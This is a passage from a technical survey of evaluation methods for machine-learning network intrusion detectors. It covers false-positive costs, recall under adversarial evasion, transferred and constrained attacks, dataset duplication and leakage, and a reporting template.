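The link carries 864 million benign flows a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 864,000 false alarms daily, and a rate of 1% produces 8.64 million. If an analyst needed one minute to dismiss each alarm, even the lower rate would occupy 1,800 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Software can group related alerts. Without grouping, the detector could flag only about one benign flow in 8.6 million to keep false alarms to 100 a day.

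Accuracy lost on clean traffic is a continuing overhead, like processor time. A defence that raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.7 million false alarms a day, even if it needs no extra computation. The operator can remove them by raising the alert threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

Precision and F1 don't solve the problem, because they depend on how common attacks are in the test data. For a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, 99% of alerts are real if half the test flows are malicious, but fewer than 9% would be real on the link above.

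Comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate is fairer. Engineers choose the threshold at which each detector flags, say, 0.1% of a separate set of benign flows, then keep that threshold while measuring recall on ordinary and altered attacks.

Zhao and Hassan's results show why it matters which false positive rate is used to measure recall. As a control, they built GIDS-Lite, a simple detector without a neural network. On a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.98 out of 1, but its recall fell from 94% at a 1% false positive rate to under 4% at 0.1%. On another dataset, OpTC, its average precision was 0.99 but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero. Attacks made up 97.6% of the OpTC test events, so almost any ranking would have had high average precision.

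Small test sets can't support claims of low false positive rates. Olukola and Rahimi tested AMDS on 5,000 benign flows, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean five false alarms. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 5,000 independent flows, its true rate could plausibly be as high as $3/5{,}000 = 0.06\%$, or about 518,000 false alarms a day on this link.

### What an attack test needs

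Attack success rates usually count only malicious flows that the detector caught before the attacker altered them. If recall without an attack is $R$ and the success rate is $A$, recall under attack is

$$R_{\text{attack}} = R\,(1-A).$$

If a detector has 50% recall and adversarial changes let 10% of the attacks it would otherwise catch evade it, it misses 55% of all attacks. Reporting only the 10% success rate would hide the overall miss rate.

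An overall evasion rate can also hide failures on less common attacks. In the *DeepWeave* tests, attackers evaded an ordinary neural network 31% of the time overall, but only 13% of the time with denial-of-service traffic, which made up 68% of the malicious flows. If the overall rate weights each class by its share of flows, about 70% of the other attacks evaded detection.

The attacker's changes also have to be feasible. *DeepWeave* let the attacker delay packets, pad them up to the length of the longest one in the flow, and add up to 20% more packets, but not alter the server's replies. These limits are sensible, but *DeepWeave* edited the flow features directly. A stronger test would alter the packets, check that the attack still works and extract the features again.

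Robustness tests should use an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. For example, the attack has to target the cleaner and the detector together if the defence includes a cleaning step, and find a change that works on average over many draws of the noise if the defence uses random noise. Ennaji and colleagues found that NIDS research had only partly addressed adaptive attacks. They also called for consistent guidelines, because differences in datasets, metrics and settings make studies hard to compare.

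A black-box test needs a query budget, and the results should show the attack's success rate at several budgets. For instance, the search program that attacked Jev succeeded more than twice as often with 300 queries as with 100.

The same applies to the size of the change. Zhao and Hassan hid attacks by adding connections to the graph, using full knowledge of the detector. In three of the eight cases where a detector had caught any attacks, adding two connections hid them all. Adding twenty was enough in six of the eight. The method doesn't work on GIDS-Lite, which doesn't use a graph model to score events, but Zhao and Hassan don't count that as evidence of robustness.

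### A large test of transferred attacks

Alatawi's September 2026 study, which included the nine-model ensembles described earlier, used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS. Of these, 82% were benign, and the rest covered 20 kinds of malicious traffic. Alatawi trained 15 detectors on a random 80% of the flows. The eight attacks on the neural network produced 205,224 altered test flows.

Average attack recall fell from 87% to 67%, but the 67% was measured on a mixture of altered flows and 230,879 unaltered attacks. If recall on the unaltered attacks stayed at 87%, the detectors caught only about 44% of the altered ones, a drop of about 43 percentage points rather than 20.

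The last two columns below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of attack flows and the share of benign flows that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | Recall, unaltered attacks | Recall, mixture | Recall, altered attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 29% | about 1% |
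| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 48% | about 1% |
| Small neural network (MLP) | 91% | 80% | 68% | about 1% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% | 75% | about 6% |

LightGBM was the hardest to evade, but it also flagged far more benign traffic. On the link with 10,000 benign flows per second, a 6% false positive rate would mean about 52 million false alarms a day. Part of LightGBM's apparent robustness may come from flagging more traffic overall. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate would show how much.

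Averaging over attacks also makes a detector look more robust than it is, because a real attacker can choose the method that works best. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, had median success rates of 82% to 88%. Other methods succeeded much less often.

Alatawi's Robustness Index combines balanced accuracy, F1 and the attack success rate in one number, which can hide the same weakness. The undefended ensembles averaged 0.74 out of 1 even though more than half of the altered flows evaded them. Alatawi also reports each measure separately. The paper describes the work as testing changes to features, not packets.

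### A benchmark with constraints

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks under attacks that obey constraints on the data. One of its five datasets is botnet traffic from CTU-13, with 756 features and 360 constraints. For example, an attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and packets can't exceed 1,500 bytes.

The attack starts with a gradient method designed to stay within the constraints. It also uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the most promising examples. An altered record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack. The table gives accuracy on the botnet data for the five kinds of network.

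| Network | No attack, ordinary training | Under attack, ordinary training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| TabNet | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

All five models had about the same accuracy before the attack, so ordinary accuracy did not predict that TabNet would fail completely. Adversarial training restored VIME's accuracy under attack, but TabNet's fell to 0.2% even without an attack. These figures appear to cover only botnet flows, since labelling everything benign would be 99.3% accurate on the full dataset. An operator would therefore also need the false positive rates.

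Simonetto and colleagues also found that, among networks with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed the constraints. The benchmark covers only neural networks, so it doesn't help an operator who uses decision trees.

### Faults in the standard datasets

A random split can put nearly identical flows in both the training and test data. If a flow appears twice and 80% of the data goes to training, the other copy of a test flow has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Memorising training flows then raises a detector's measured recall. If the detector has memorised copies of 55% of the test attacks and catches 60% of the rest, its measured recall is $0.55 + 0.45 \times 0.6 = 82\%$.

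Exact copies of records are common in some datasets. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that 54.8% of the 46.8 million rows in a dataset of traffic from connected devices were duplicates. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed 18% of flows even from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, because they were duplicates or had conflicting labels. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that the more duplicates a traffic dataset contained, the better a simple comparison with stored examples performed.

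*Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) points out that repeated records in the training data can reflect how common an attack is, so they aren't always a fault. The bias comes from overlap between the training and test data.

For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, exact duplicates may be a smaller problem than near-copies. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports few duplicates in the dataset, but it also reports faults in the features and labels, some of which *ST-GAT* (2026) attributes to CICFlowMeter. Even so, a single password-guessing campaign can produce thousands of similar flows, most of which remain after exact duplicates are removed. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that random splits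 put flows from the same campaign in both the training and test sets.

Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested detectors on whole campaigns held out from training. On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score fell from 0.997 with a random 70/30 split to 0.596 in this test. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the best score in the same test was 0.767, and that detector missed 31% of attacks.

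Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall on CIC-IDS2017. Some held-out campaigns used tools absent from the training data, which makes the task harder, and the model settings also changed. On a corrected version of the dataset, the best F1 score with campaigns held out was 0.949, so faulty labels and features probably caused much of the fall. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists repaired versions of both CIC datasets.

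Testing on a second dataset exposes further weaknesses. A random forest that Campos trained on CIC-IDS2017 caught 68% of attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but one trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 caught only 40% of those in CIC-IDS2017. The two datasets come from the same institute and contain similar attacks, so attacks on a company's own network could be even harder to detect.

These faults affect robustness tests too. An altered flow may still closely resemble a training flow from the same campaign, which can make a detector look robust when it has only memorised the campaign. Alatawi's random split does not rule this out. Campos rejected similar NetFlow datasets because they don't preserve the time boundaries needed to separate campaigns.

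### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor or GPU model, number of cores, memory and batch size |
| Load | Flows per second, the mix of traffic, and the share of the detector's capacity in use |
| Timing | p50 and p99 latency from the first packet to the decision, with feature extraction listed separately |
| Throughput before loss | The highest rate at which the detector processes every flow |
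| Overhead | Inference and training time as ratios to the undefended system, along with the absolute times |
| Recall without an attack | Recall at a fixed false positive rate such as 0.1%, for each kind of attack, with whole campaigns held out and on a second dataset |
| Recall under attack | The same measure at the same threshold, with the permitted changes, the attacker's knowledge and the query budget |
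| Worst case under hostile load | Throughput and p99 when an attacker triggers as much work as possible |
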